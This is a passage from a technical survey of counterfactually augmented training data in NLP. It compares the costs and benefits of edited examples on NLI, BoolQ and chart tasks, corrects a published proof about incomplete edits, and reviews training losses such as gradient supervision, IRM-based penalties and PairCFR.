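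On the negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, models trained on the edited data did worse than those trained on the ordinary pairs or on the seeds alone. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened an association between negation and contradiction already in the seeds. This could happen if workers often flipped a label by inserting a negation, a risk that *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* describes.

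They also tested their models on HANS, but every model scored below 3%, presumably on the non-entailed pairs, so they did not report the results in detail. More than 6,600 general-purpose edits did almost nothing to stop models from relying on word overlap, whereas a few hundred swapped sentences had made BERT far more accurate on the non-entailed overlap pairs. The two experiments used different models and different amounts of ordinary data, but the contrast fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that experts might guide crowdworkers towards edits that target a known shortcut.

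### Less variety per example

Huang and colleagues' explanation for the missing advantage is that an edited example repeats most of its seed. They counted the distinct sequences of one to four words (n-grams) in each training set:

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 seeds and edits | 1,700 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
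| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

Adding the edits to the seeds roughly doubled the number of four-word sequences, and accuracy on MNLI also rose. But the edited set still had only about 70% as many sequences as the ordinary set. Each edit added about three new ones, compared with nearly six for each further ordinary pair.

This explains why edits might be worth less than new examples, but it can't fully explain the results. If variety alone determined accuracy on MNLI, the edited set should have done worse than the ordinary one, but the two did about equally well. Perhaps the edits made up for their repetitiveness by teaching something that ordinary pairs do not, or perhaps the extra variety in the ordinary pairs mattered little. Three training sets are too few to tell which, since any added text raises both the size of a set and its n-gram count.

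### A budget for yes/no questions

Khashabi and colleagues gave crowdworkers about 4,000 questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions that a model answers from a passage. They asked the workers to edit each question by adding or removing up to four terms so that its answer changed. Workers kept editing until a RoBERTa trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer, though it did not have to be wrong. Three other workers then answered each new question, and the researchers dropped any that the workers disagreed on or that the passage did not answer. A further check ensured that each question made sense on its own. The final dataset had 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each containing an original question and its edits.

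The edited questions were much harder for the model but not for people. RoBERTa scored 86.1% on BoolQ and 68.7% on the expanded set, while people scored 89.0% and 89.4%.

To compare edits with new questions, Khashabi and colleagues defined the cost ratio r as the price of an edit divided by the price of a new question. If a new question costs 1 unit, a cluster of c questions costs 1 for the seed and r for each of the c − 1 edits. A budget b therefore pays for C clusters, where

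b = (1 + (c − 1)r)C

With a budget of 1,500 units and no edits, a researcher gets 1,500 questions. With clusters of four and r = 1/3, each cluster costs 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2 units, so the same budget buys 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions. Other cost ratios give the following:

| Cost ratio r | Cost of a cluster of four | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,154 | 4,615 |
| 1/3 | 2.0 | 750 | 3,000 |
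| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 375 | 1,500 |

Larger clusters yield more questions for the same budget, but never more than 1/r per unit, however many edits each seed receives. The number per unit is c / (1 + (c − 1)r). At r = 0.6, clusters of four already give 1.43 questions per unit, and the limit is 1.67.

The equal-size baseline is the case r = 1, where an edited question costs as much as a new one. Khashabi and colleagues tested this with a fixed total of 3,700 questions, split into clusters of one, two, three or four. Cluster size made no difference to the accuracy of a RoBERTa-large model on two of the three test sets. They also tested r = 0, where edits are free, with a fixed number of 1,000 seeds, and larger clusters gave steadily better results. Huang and colleagues likewise found that edits for NLI improved on the seeds alone but only matched an equal number of new examples.

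Khashabi and colleagues conclude from the parity at r = 1 that editing existing examples may be as good as collecting more when new ones are hard to get, as in a language with few speakers online.

### How large the gains are

When edits are cheaper than new questions, the same budget buys more questions, and the extra ones do help. *More Bang for Your Buck* claims that if an edit costs up to 0.6 times as much as a new question, models trained on clusters are 9% more robust and generalise 4.5% better than models trained on separate questions, while doing as well on BoolQ itself. Robustness means accuracy on Gardner and colleagues' BoolQ contrast set, and generalisation means accuracy on yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset.

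The paper is inconsistent about where these gains occur. One passage reports gains of about 10% and 5% at r = 1/3, while a caption reports 3–5% at r = 0.6. The larger figures probably describe the cheaper edits better.

The test sets are also small. The contrast set has 339 questions and the MultiRC sample has 260, so if the gains are in percentage points, they amount to about 31 and 12 questions. A score of around 75% on 260 questions has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a gain of 4.5 points is weak evidence. Khashabi and colleagues averaged over five random samples of the training data, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the test questions stay the same. The evidence for the gain in robustness is stronger.

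Results from the full datasets are another reason for caution. This table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, after training on BoolQ, on the expanded set, or on both:

| Test set | Trained on BoolQ | Trained on the expanded set | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 71.1 | 69.3 | 76.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.3 | 76.5 | 78.8 |

Training on the expanded set alone lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 7.5 points and didn't improve it on the experts' contrast set, even though both the training data and the test consisted largely of small edits. Training on both sets gave the best results on the contrast set and MultiRC and barely lowered accuracy on BoolQ, but that model also had the most training data.

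### What an edit costs

The case for edits therefore depends on r, and there is little evidence that r is low. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question. They did not know what a BoolQ question had cost, so they assumed a typical price of $0.60 for writing one, which gives r = 1/3.

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured annotation time directly. Their 19 professional annotators wrote 8,500 NLI examples with each of five procedures. The standard procedure, taken from MNLI, gave annotators an empty box for each of the three hypotheses. In two of the others, the boxes already held text to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. All five procedures took three to four minutes per premise, although Bowman and colleagues had expected editing to save time, so r is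 about 1 by this measure.

Another variant gave the annotators whole paragraphs as premises, averaging 67 words instead of 23, and it took no longer either. Reading and typing seem to take little of the time, and most of it probably goes into thinking of a sentence that fits the label, which an annotator has to do whether the box starts empty or pre-filled.

The annotators turned unlabelled text into new hypotheses, whereas those working for Kaushik and colleagues or Khashabi and colleagues started from a finished example and reversed its label. Making several edits to one question about one passage may well be faster. But prices from the period don't show that edits are cheap. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports paying $0.30 to $0.40 for each new hypothesis, at a target of $15 an hour, while Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for a rewrite, at about half that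 hourly rate. The comparison is loose because many of those rewrites were of whole film reviews, which take longer.

If an edit costs as much as a new question (r = 1), the two papers from 2020 agree. Huang and colleagues conclude, based on the timings of Bowman and colleagues, that crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data under current procedures. Khashabi and colleagues would agree that at that price edits are only as good as new questions.

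Bowman and colleagues also used their five datasets for an equal-size comparison of how much NLI training helps on other tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each dataset, then on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The average score was 67.3 without NLI data, 72.2 with hypotheses written from scratch, 69.6 with edited copies of the premise, and 70.3 with edited versions of a similar sentence.

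Yet the edited data had fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the hypotheses got 57.9% of the labels right when annotators wrote the hypotheses from scratch, 45.1% when they edited a similar sentence and 40.4% when they edited the premise. Editing the premise also nearly removed the link between negation and contradiction, whereas Huang and colleagues suspected that their edits had the opposite effect. The edited data still did not transfer better. Bowman and colleagues suggest that writing from scratch produces a kind of creativity that helps in pretraining, and that the shortcuts are a tolerable side effect.

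### When a language model writes the edits

Language models have made the edits themselves almost free. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to write 29,000 examples that pair a changed answer with an invented supporting passage. Generating them cost $77.83, or about a quarter of a cent for each example left after the same model filtered out the incoherent ones. If a human-written question costs $0.60, r falls to about 0.005, and the budget of 1,500 units buys about 5,900 questions in clusters of four instead of 3,000.

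That sum leaves out human checking, which can cost far more than writing the edits. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost of labelling a short TikTok comment at $0.083 for a human and $0.001 for GPT-5.2. If one person checks each machine-made edit at the human price, r rises to about 0.14 and the budget buys about 4,200 questions. If three people check each edit, as Khashabi and colleagues arranged, r is about 0.42 and the budget buys about 2,650, fewer than with the $0.20 human edits. Checking a question against a passage would cost more than labelling a short comment, so the budget would buy even fewer questions in practice.

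A model can also do the checking, but the price depends heavily on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most $0.0025 per example for a model run on one's own hardware and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the £0.41 that three crowdworkers cost. These estimates don't establish whether cheap edits are accurate enough to use without human checks.

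Generating examples with a model makes new ones cheaper too. If a model writes both the seeds and the edits, each costs a fraction of a cent, but r may again be close to 1. Edits are then worth using only if the trained model learns more from each one than from a new example.

The formula also counts every question as equally useful, which is less plausible when examples are cheap and plentiful. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic training data at equal cost. Each example was a pair of responses with a judgement of which was better, and cost an estimated $1.30 if human or $0.01 to $0.02 if synthetic. Synthetic data gave better results at every budget where they tested both, up to $1,000, but most of its benefit came in the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or fell. Banerjee and colleagues think further examples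 added less because they all came from one small model, much as Huang and colleagues attribute the limited value of edits to their lack of variety. On the helpfulness task, two of the three models trained on human data did better than the best synthetic result, but only at $13,000.

### Recent tests with equal numbers

Two recent studies found that edits beat the same number of ordinary examples. Both trained a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher, from very few examples. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) compared k original examples with k/2 originals plus an edit of each, for k between 8 and 512. The edits were small changes that reversed the teacher's prediction. Models trained on the half-and-half sets did better on six datasets, most clearly when k was 64 or less. With eight film reviews,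 the gain for one training method was more than 10 points.

Hamman and colleagues explain this with logistic regression, a simple classifier. If the teacher gives an example x the probability p of belonging to a class, the information that x provides about the classifier's weights is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 on the boundary between the classes, where p = 0.5, and 0.0475 where p = 0.95, so an example on the boundary provides about as much information as five confident ones. An example edited just enough to reverse the teacher's prediction lies near the boundary.

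The argument is less convincing for edits to real text. Hamman and colleagues give "I loved the movie" and "I hated the movie" as an example of an original and its edit, and a good teacher would be confident about both. The student also learns from the teacher's exact probabilities, which crowdworkers' labels don't supply, so the result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) extended the method to questions that a model answers from a passage. GPT-4o-mini replaced the answer in the passage with another name, place, date or number, and a filter kept only the edits that made the teacher model give the new answer. Each attempt at an edit took about three seconds. With equal numbers of examples, the edits raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 66.4 to 69.3 for T5 models and from 66.2 to 67.7 for Qwen2.5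 models. On datasets from other sources, the gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

But the baseline was weak. Both sets of originals were the questions the teacher was least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta show that these make poor training data. With 100 questions and no edits, the least certain third gave an F1 score of 66.0 and the other two thirds gave 72 to 73. Choosing easier new questions therefore raised F1 by at least 6 points, at least twice as much as adding edits to the hard ones. They did not test edits against easier new questions.

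How the model trains on the edits may matter more than how many there are. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, had GPT-5 change the plotting code of charts so that the answer to a question changed, for example by making one bar shorter than another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, and tested it on two sets of questions about real charts, CharXiv and ChartQA:

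| Training data | CharXiv | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 original charts | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 originals and 4,000 edits, as separate examples | 65.1 | 85.2 |
| The same 4,000 originals and edits, as pairs | 68.9 | 87.0 |
| 300,000 ordinary examples | 67.4 | 85.3 |

Training on the edits as separate examples made almost no difference, even compared with training on the originals alone. In the third row, the model learned to prefer the answer that fits the chart it sees over the one that fits the other chart in the pair, and it did better than a model fine-tuned on 300,000 ordinary examples. The training method changed along with the data, though, so the gain can't be credited to the edits alone. Ordinary fine-tuning, which Huang and Khashabi and their colleagues used, treats each example separately and doesn't indicate that two of them differ in one detail.

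## Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

A pair of examples that differ in one detail teaches a model that the detail matters, but can also teach it to ignore everything else. Suppose the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis a contradiction. Across the two examples, every word except the verb appears once with each label, so a word-counting classifier gives all the weight to the verb. If the next hypothesis keeps "eating" but changes "two" to "three", the classifier misses the contradiction.

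The example comes from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, in which Nitish Joshi and He He (2022) argue that the same thing happens in real datasets. They offer this as an explanation for why CAD often does no better than ordinary data on out-of-distribution tests.

### When edits cover only part of the evidence

Their argument starts from a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has a robust part x_r and a spurious part x_s:

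x_r = yμ_r + noise

x_s = yμ_s + noise

The vectors μ_r and μ_s have length 1, and the noise is independent with variance 1. The link between y and x_r is the same everywhere, while the link between y and x_s can change in new data.

The two parts behave identically in ordinary data, so a regression that predicts y from such data cannot distinguish them and gives them weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. The robust solution, which is the best model that ignores the spurious part, has weights μ_r/2 and 0.

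A complete edit changes all of x_r to the values it would have under the opposite label and leaves x_s unchanged. In the combined data, x_s no longer predicts the label, just as "horror" doesn't in the film reviews, so the regression gives x_s no weight and finds the robust solution.

An incomplete edit changes only some of the robust features, so x_r has an edited part x₁ and an unedited part x₂. In the example with the children, x₁ is the verb and x₂ is the number of children. We write a for the squared length of x₁'s share of μ_r, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the robust signal the edits cover. Like x_s, x₂ keeps its value while the label flips, so the regression gives it no weight either. Only x₁ keeps a weight, equal to its share of μ_r divided by 1 + a.

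Incomplete edits therefore remove both a shortcut and some good evidence. To compare these effects, Joshi and He consider new data in which x_s is pure noise, and define a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the robust solution. A model trained without edits has an error of 1/6. By their Proposition 1, training on incomplete edits raises the error above 1/6 whenever a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

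That threshold appears to be a mistake. Working through the algebra from the stated assumptions gives the error with incomplete edits as

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

which equals 1/6 at a = 1/2. The two results differ in one term of the proof, the one that multiplies the robust model's output by the edited model's. The published proof gives this term the value a, because it treats x₁ and x₂ as uncorrelated in the test data. But both follow the label, so they are correlated, and an earlier step of the same proof takes this into account. The correct value is 2a/(1 + a). Accuracy also breaks even at one half:

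| Share of robust signal edited (a) | Error, corrected | Error, as published | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.17 | 0.17 | 76.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 78.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 81.4% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.1% |

Both formulas predict that edits do harm when a = 0.25 and help when a = 0.8. When a is between 0.5 and 0.767, the published formula predicts harm and the corrected one predicts a benefit. Under the corrected formula, incomplete edits can still make a model worse, but only if they miss more than half of the robust signal.

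The break-even point also depends on how the shortcut relates to the label in the new data. If the shortcut still works there, the model trained without edits scores 92.1%, and even complete edits lower accuracy. If the link between x_s and the label reverses, that model does no better than guessing, and any edit to a robust feature helps. MNLI has cues similar to SNLI's, so it is closer to the first case than a challenge set is.

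### Six types of edit

Real text has no list of robust features, so Joshi and He used the kind of change as a stand-in. They sorted the edits in two existing datasets, the NLI pairs of Kaushik and colleagues and the yes/no questions of Khashabi and colleagues, into six types. The last two columns count seeds and edits together:

| Edit type | What the editor did | NLI | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
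| Negation | Added or removed a word such as "not" | 200 | 683 |
| Quantifier | Changed a number word, such as "many" to "three" | 344 | 414 |
| Word replacement | Swapped a few words for others of the same grammatical class, such as "swimming" for "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | Only added words, such as "tall" before "man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | Only removed words | 562 | 44 |
| Phrase replacement | Swapped a short phrase, such as "saw" for "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |

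The crowdworkers who edited the NLI pairs rarely changed a negation or a number, though both are common ways to contradict a sentence.

For NLI, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. They then tested each model on every type. These are the average accuracies over five runs, in percent:

| Training data | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
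|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions did best on the type of edit they were trained on. On other types, models trained on edited data did worse than models trained on ordinary pairs in 11 of 15 comparisons. The largest loss was on negation edits, where training on insertions gave 55.0% and training on ordinary pairs gave 69.3%. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because that category includes many edits that resemble the other types.

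Two details weaken this result. The negation test has only 80 examples, so the 14-point gap is about 11 examples. The table also rests on one sample of training data, and the choice of sample matters a great deal. When Joshi and He averaged over five samples, the models trained on word replacements and on phrase replacements beat the model trained on ordinary pairs on all six types, seen and unseen. Only the model trained on insertions still did worse, on four of its five unseen types, scoring 57.8% on negation against 66.8% for ordinary pairs. Overall, training on edits lost in 4 of 15 comparisons, down from 11 with the single sample.

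The harm also mostly disappears when ordinary examples dominate the training set. In another test, models trained on 7,000 examples, 10% of which were edits of a single type. Adding insertions made no difference on negation edits (77.3% either way). On a test of all the edit types, models trained on each edited set scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than models trained on ordinary pairs.

The yes/no questions gave a similar result. Models trained only on edited questions did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He instead replaced 683 of the 9,427 training examples with edited data of a single type. Models trained on this mix did better than models trained on the original questions alone in 10 of 12 comparisons on edit types not seen in training. Training on word replacements, for example, raised accuracy on quantifier edits from 61.0% to 70.8%. The two losses came from training on negation edits,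 and neither was larger than 3 points.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the linear model does. A model learns most from edits of the type it is tested on, and can do worse on other types if its training set is small and consists almost entirely of one type.

### More types, more examples and better pretraining

If missing edit types are the problem, adding types should help even when the number of examples stays the same. Joshi and He began with 1,400 examples of insertions and their seeds, then added one type at a time while keeping the total at 1,400. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types, and training on the set with all the types gave higher accuracy than training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. However, insertions had transferred worst in the earlier test, so some of the rise may come from using fewer of them. Repeating the experiment starting with other edit types would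 separate the two explanations.

Adding more edited examples did not have the same effect. On MNLI, edited data beat an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, ordinary pairs did better. This helps reconcile the gain at 1,400 examples with Huang and colleagues' null result at 8,300. For the yes/no questions, edited data roughly matched ordinary data at about 1,000 examples, and adding more edited questions lowered the score on MultiRC.

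According to Joshi and He, this happens because a new ordinary example can add a kind of evidence the training set lacked, while a new edit more often repeats a change that the workers have already made many times. The model gains little from the repeated change and may come to rely too heavily on it.

Better pretraining reduces the benefit further. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on the full edited NLI dataset and 59.7% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He connect this to Tu and colleagues' finding that better pretrained models learn more from the rare informative examples in ordinary data. If RoBERTa can already learn from the few SNLI pairs whose labels depend on a number or a negation, then replacing ordinary pairs with edits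 makes its training data less varied and teaches it little new.

### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

Narrow editing habits, such as inserting "no" to make a contradiction, can also create the kind of cue that CAD is supposed to remove.

Joshi and He counted the labels of SNLI examples whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't". Most were contradictions in the seed examples, and the share was larger still in the edited data. They then tested models on examples where this cue gives the wrong answer:

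| Training data | Negation stress test | MNLI non-contradictions with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| Edited data of the same size | 49.6 | 55.7 |

The stress test adds the odd phrase "and false is not true", but this phrase is unlikely to be the cause of the drop of nearly 8 points on both tests, because the second test uses natural MNLI sentences.

The edits also strengthened the word-overlap shortcut. Among examples where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, the share labeled entailment was higher in the edited data than in the seeds. Workers may have caused this by deleting details the premise didn't support, such as "while camping", which removed words the premise lacked. The effect is hard to measure on HANS, because models trained on ordinary pairs and models trained on edited data both scored below 10% on its non-entailed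 examples.

### Training the model to follow the edit

Joshi and He suggest two remedies. One is to collect more varied edits, perhaps with the help of a language model. The other is to change the training objective so that the model relies less on the edited features.

An early method that uses the pairing of seeds and edits, which ordinary fine-tuning ignores, came from Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*. Represent a seed example as a vector x_i and its edit as x_j. The difference x_j − x_i is the direction in which the text moved when its label changed. The gradient g of the model's output at x_i is the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. The method adds a loss that brings the two into line:

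L_GS = 1 − cos(g, x_j − x_i)

This is 0 when the two directions match, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The total loss is the usual one plus λ·L_GS, where λ sets the strength of the new term.

Teney and colleagues tried this on the film reviews and NLI pairs of Kaushik and colleagues, using small networks that average word vectors and ignore word order. As a control, they also applied the loss to randomly matched pairs. These are the accuracies, in percent, on text from other sources:

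| Training | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| Originals and edits | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| Originals and edits, with L_GS | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| Originals and edits, with L_GS on random pairs | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

On reviews, the loss added 0.8 to 2.3 points, and random pairs made the model much worse, so the pairing clearly mattered. On NLI, the edits alone lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 42.4%, and adding the loss raised it to 46.8%, less than a point above training without edits. Random pairs raised it to 45.7%, three quarters of the gain from the loss, so most of that gain didn't depend on which edit belonged to which seed.

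The loss can also make a model ignore features that nobody edited. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so aligning it with the edits puts all the weight on x₁ and none on x₂, the outcome Joshi and He warn about. A neural network can have a different gradient at each example, so its gradient can match a verb edit in one example and a number edit in another. But the loss still doesn't reward using a feature that nobody edited.

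### Two penalties against myopia

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this problem "myopia", meaning that the model relies on the edited features and neglects the rest. They analyse it with a linear classifier much like Joshi and He's, and measure a classifier's quality by the angle between its weights and those of the robust classifier. With Joshi and He's numbers, Fan and colleagues' formula also gives a break-even point of a = 1/2, which supports the correction to Proposition 1.

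Their training loss has three terms:

L = L_P + α·L_IRM + β·L_OCD

L_P is the ordinary prediction loss on every example. The weights α and β were both 0.1 for BERT and RoBERTa.

L_IRM is named after invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features that work equally well in several sets of data. Here the sets are the originals and the edits. Multiplying the model's output scores by a number ω makes its predictions more confident when ω is above 1 and less confident when it is below. L_IRM takes the slope of each set's loss with respect to ω at ω = 1, squares the two slopes and adds them. If the model relies on genre words that help on the originals and mislead on the edits, a larger ω would reduce the loss on the originals and a smaller one would reduce it on the edits, so the penalty is large.

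L_OCD compares the two members of a pair. The last layer of a classifier has one vector for each label, and scores a text by how far its internal representation h extends along that vector. The remainder of h, at right angles to the vector, has no effect on that label's score. Fan and colleagues treat this remainder as a stand-in for the irrelevant features, which a minimal edit should leave alone. They write it h_⊥ for the seed and h*_⊥ for the edit, each taken with respect to its own label, and penalise the squared distance between them:

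L_OCD = ‖h_⊥ − h*_⊥‖²

This discourages the model from using incidental differences between a seed and its edit.

The two penalties improved every model on out-of-distribution text. With the human-edited film reviews, average accuracy on three other sets of reviews rose from 88.4% to 90.1% for BERT and from 91.6% to 93.0% for RoBERTa. With the NLI pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose from 63.5% to 64.7% for BERT and from 71.0% to 72.7% for RoBERTa. The largest gain, 5.9 points, was for RoBERTa trained on reviews rewritten by software, but it reached only 87.5%, compared with 90.3% for RoBERTa trained on the original reviews alone.

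The errors also fit myopia. RoBERTa trained on edited reviews was more likely to misjudge sentences whose verdict depends on their structure, such as one that begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained on originals gave this sentence a 99% chance of being positive, the model with both penalties gave it 78%, and the model trained on edits leaned slightly negative. Workers who make minimal edits usually change words of praise or blame and leave words like "but" in place, so the edited data do little to train a model to use them.

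In the linear model, no such penalty can separate the unedited robust feature x₂ from the shortcut x_s, because both agree with the label in the originals and disagree with it in the edits. A training method can use both or neither, but it can't pick out x₂. Using both a little may still help. Fan and colleagues show that a mixture of the classifier trained on originals and the one trained on edits is closer to the robust solution than either. With a = 1/2, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the robust weights, and the best mixture reaches 0.82. Robust features are easier to tell from shortcuts in real datasets, because workers edit different features in different examples, and pretraining may already favour some features over others.

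### Contrastive losses

In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the ordinary loss. Suppose a positive seed has an edited feature of 1 and an unedited feature of 1, and its negative edit has the values −1 and 1. A classifier with weights w_r and w_c gives the seed a score of w_r + w_c and the edit −w_r + w_c. The weight w_c raises both scores equally, so it can't help separate them. With w_r = 2, the combined loss on the pair is 0.25 when w_c = 0, 0.36 when w_c = 1 and 0.71 when w_c = 2. Training on such pairs therefore pushes w_c towards zero, even if the unedited feature is good evidence elsewhere.

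Their remedy adds a contrastive loss, which acts on the model's internal representations instead of its predictions. For each example i in a batch, the examples with the same label are its positives and those with a different label are its negatives. Each seed shares a batch with its edits, so the negatives always include them. For one positive p, the loss is

L_CL = −log [ exp(s_ip/τ) / (exp(s_ip/τ) + Σ_n exp(s_in/τ)) ]

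and the method averages this over all the positives. Here s is the cosine similarity between two representations, the sum runs over the negatives n, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls when an example moves closer to its positives and further from its negatives. The full objective is λ·L_CL + (1 − λ)·L_CE, where L_CE is the ordinary loss.

An edit starts out very similar to the original example, so it has a strong influence on the representation. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8 to the example, the edit 0.7 and an unrelated negative 0.1, with τ = 0.3. The loss is 0.60, and it falls to 0.21 if training lowers the edit's similarity to 0.2. The other negatives differ from the example in many ways, and Qiu and colleagues argue that pushing them away rewards the model for using unedited features too. They prove that the gradient of the loss involves every feature,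 but not that the trained model gives useful weight to the unedited ones.

In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues also reran the two earlier methods on the same data. The sentiment scores average four sources other than IMDb. The NLI scores average two MNLI sets and three stress tests, and every figure is a percentage:

| Training | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | NLI, BERT | NLI, RoBERTa |
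|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of originals, ordinary loss | 85.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Originals and back-translations, contrastive loss | 85.8 | 89.3 | 52.4 | 65.9 |
| Edits, ordinary loss | 86.3 | 87.7 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| Edits, loss of Teney and colleagues | 86.6 | 88.2 | 54.2 | 65.1 |
| Edits, losses of Fan and colleagues | 86.3 | 89.0 | 54.8 | 64.7 |
| Edits, *PairCFR* | 87.7 | 89.9 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

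*PairCFR* had the best average in every column, though its advantage over training on edits with the ordinary loss was a modest 1.3 to 3.0 points. For RoBERTa, much of the gain over plain training didn't require edits. A contrastive loss on originals and their back-translations gained 2.1 points on sentiment and 1.3 on NLI, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 for *PairCFR*. Edits mattered for BERT on NLI, where the same loss without them gained nothing.

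The new objective also recovered some of the accuracy that models lose on negation when trained on edits. On the negation stress test, training on edits with the ordinary loss lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 52.5% to 45.8%, much as Joshi and He had found, while *PairCFR* raised it to 55.2%. BERT's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.4% with the ordinary loss and recovered only to 39.2% with *PairCFR*.

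Qiu and colleagues tested the contrastive loss and the shared batches separately to find out which part of the method mattered. For RoBERTa on NLI, the average was 63.8% with neither, 65.3% with the contrastive loss alone, 66.0% with shared batches alone and 66.8% with both. Putting a seed and its edits in one batch is an unusually easy change because it alters no labels and adds no new loss, but it doesn't always help. With T5, shared batches and the ordinary loss lowered the NLI average by about a point.

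They also varied the number of edits per seed. With T5, the NLI average rose from 58.6% with one edit per seed to 64.5% with four, compared with 61.2% from 20,000 ordinary pairs. They credit the variety of the edits, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples. Joshi and He's test is better evidence about the effect of variety because it kept the total number of examples fixed.

Bae and colleagues added the other kind of contrastive example, the label-preserving edit. Their loss works on triplets of an original, a copy that should stay close to it and a copy that should move away. The close copy has some unimportant words, such as articles, replaced with a placeholder. To decide which words are unimportant, they delete each grammatical class in turn and see whether accuracy falls. The distant copy is a label-flipping edit by a language model. The loss is

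max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + m)

where d is the distance between representations, x⁺ is the close copy, x⁻ is the distant one and m is a margin. It reaches zero once the label-flipping edit is further away than the label-preserving one by at least m.

On the two sets of hard MNLI examples, RoBERTa-large averaged 73.6% without training on edits and 71.6% after training on the human edits. Training on the language model's edits gave 68.8% with the ordinary loss and 74.5% with the triplet method. The triplet method therefore scored 5.7 points higher than the ordinary loss, but less than a point higher than training without edits.

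All of these text experiments used models that are small by current standards. The largest model Qiu and colleagues trained had about 250 million parameters. In October 2026, Kehelella and Dutta noted that fine-tuning large language models on edited examples had received little attention. The nearest evidence from a newer model is Bao and colleagues' chart experiment, in which the edits helped only when used as pairs.

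## Counting which words predict the label after editing

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He counted how often three negation words appeared with each label, and found that editing had strengthened the words' link to the contradiction label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) counted every word in a dataset this way and worked out how editing should change the counts.

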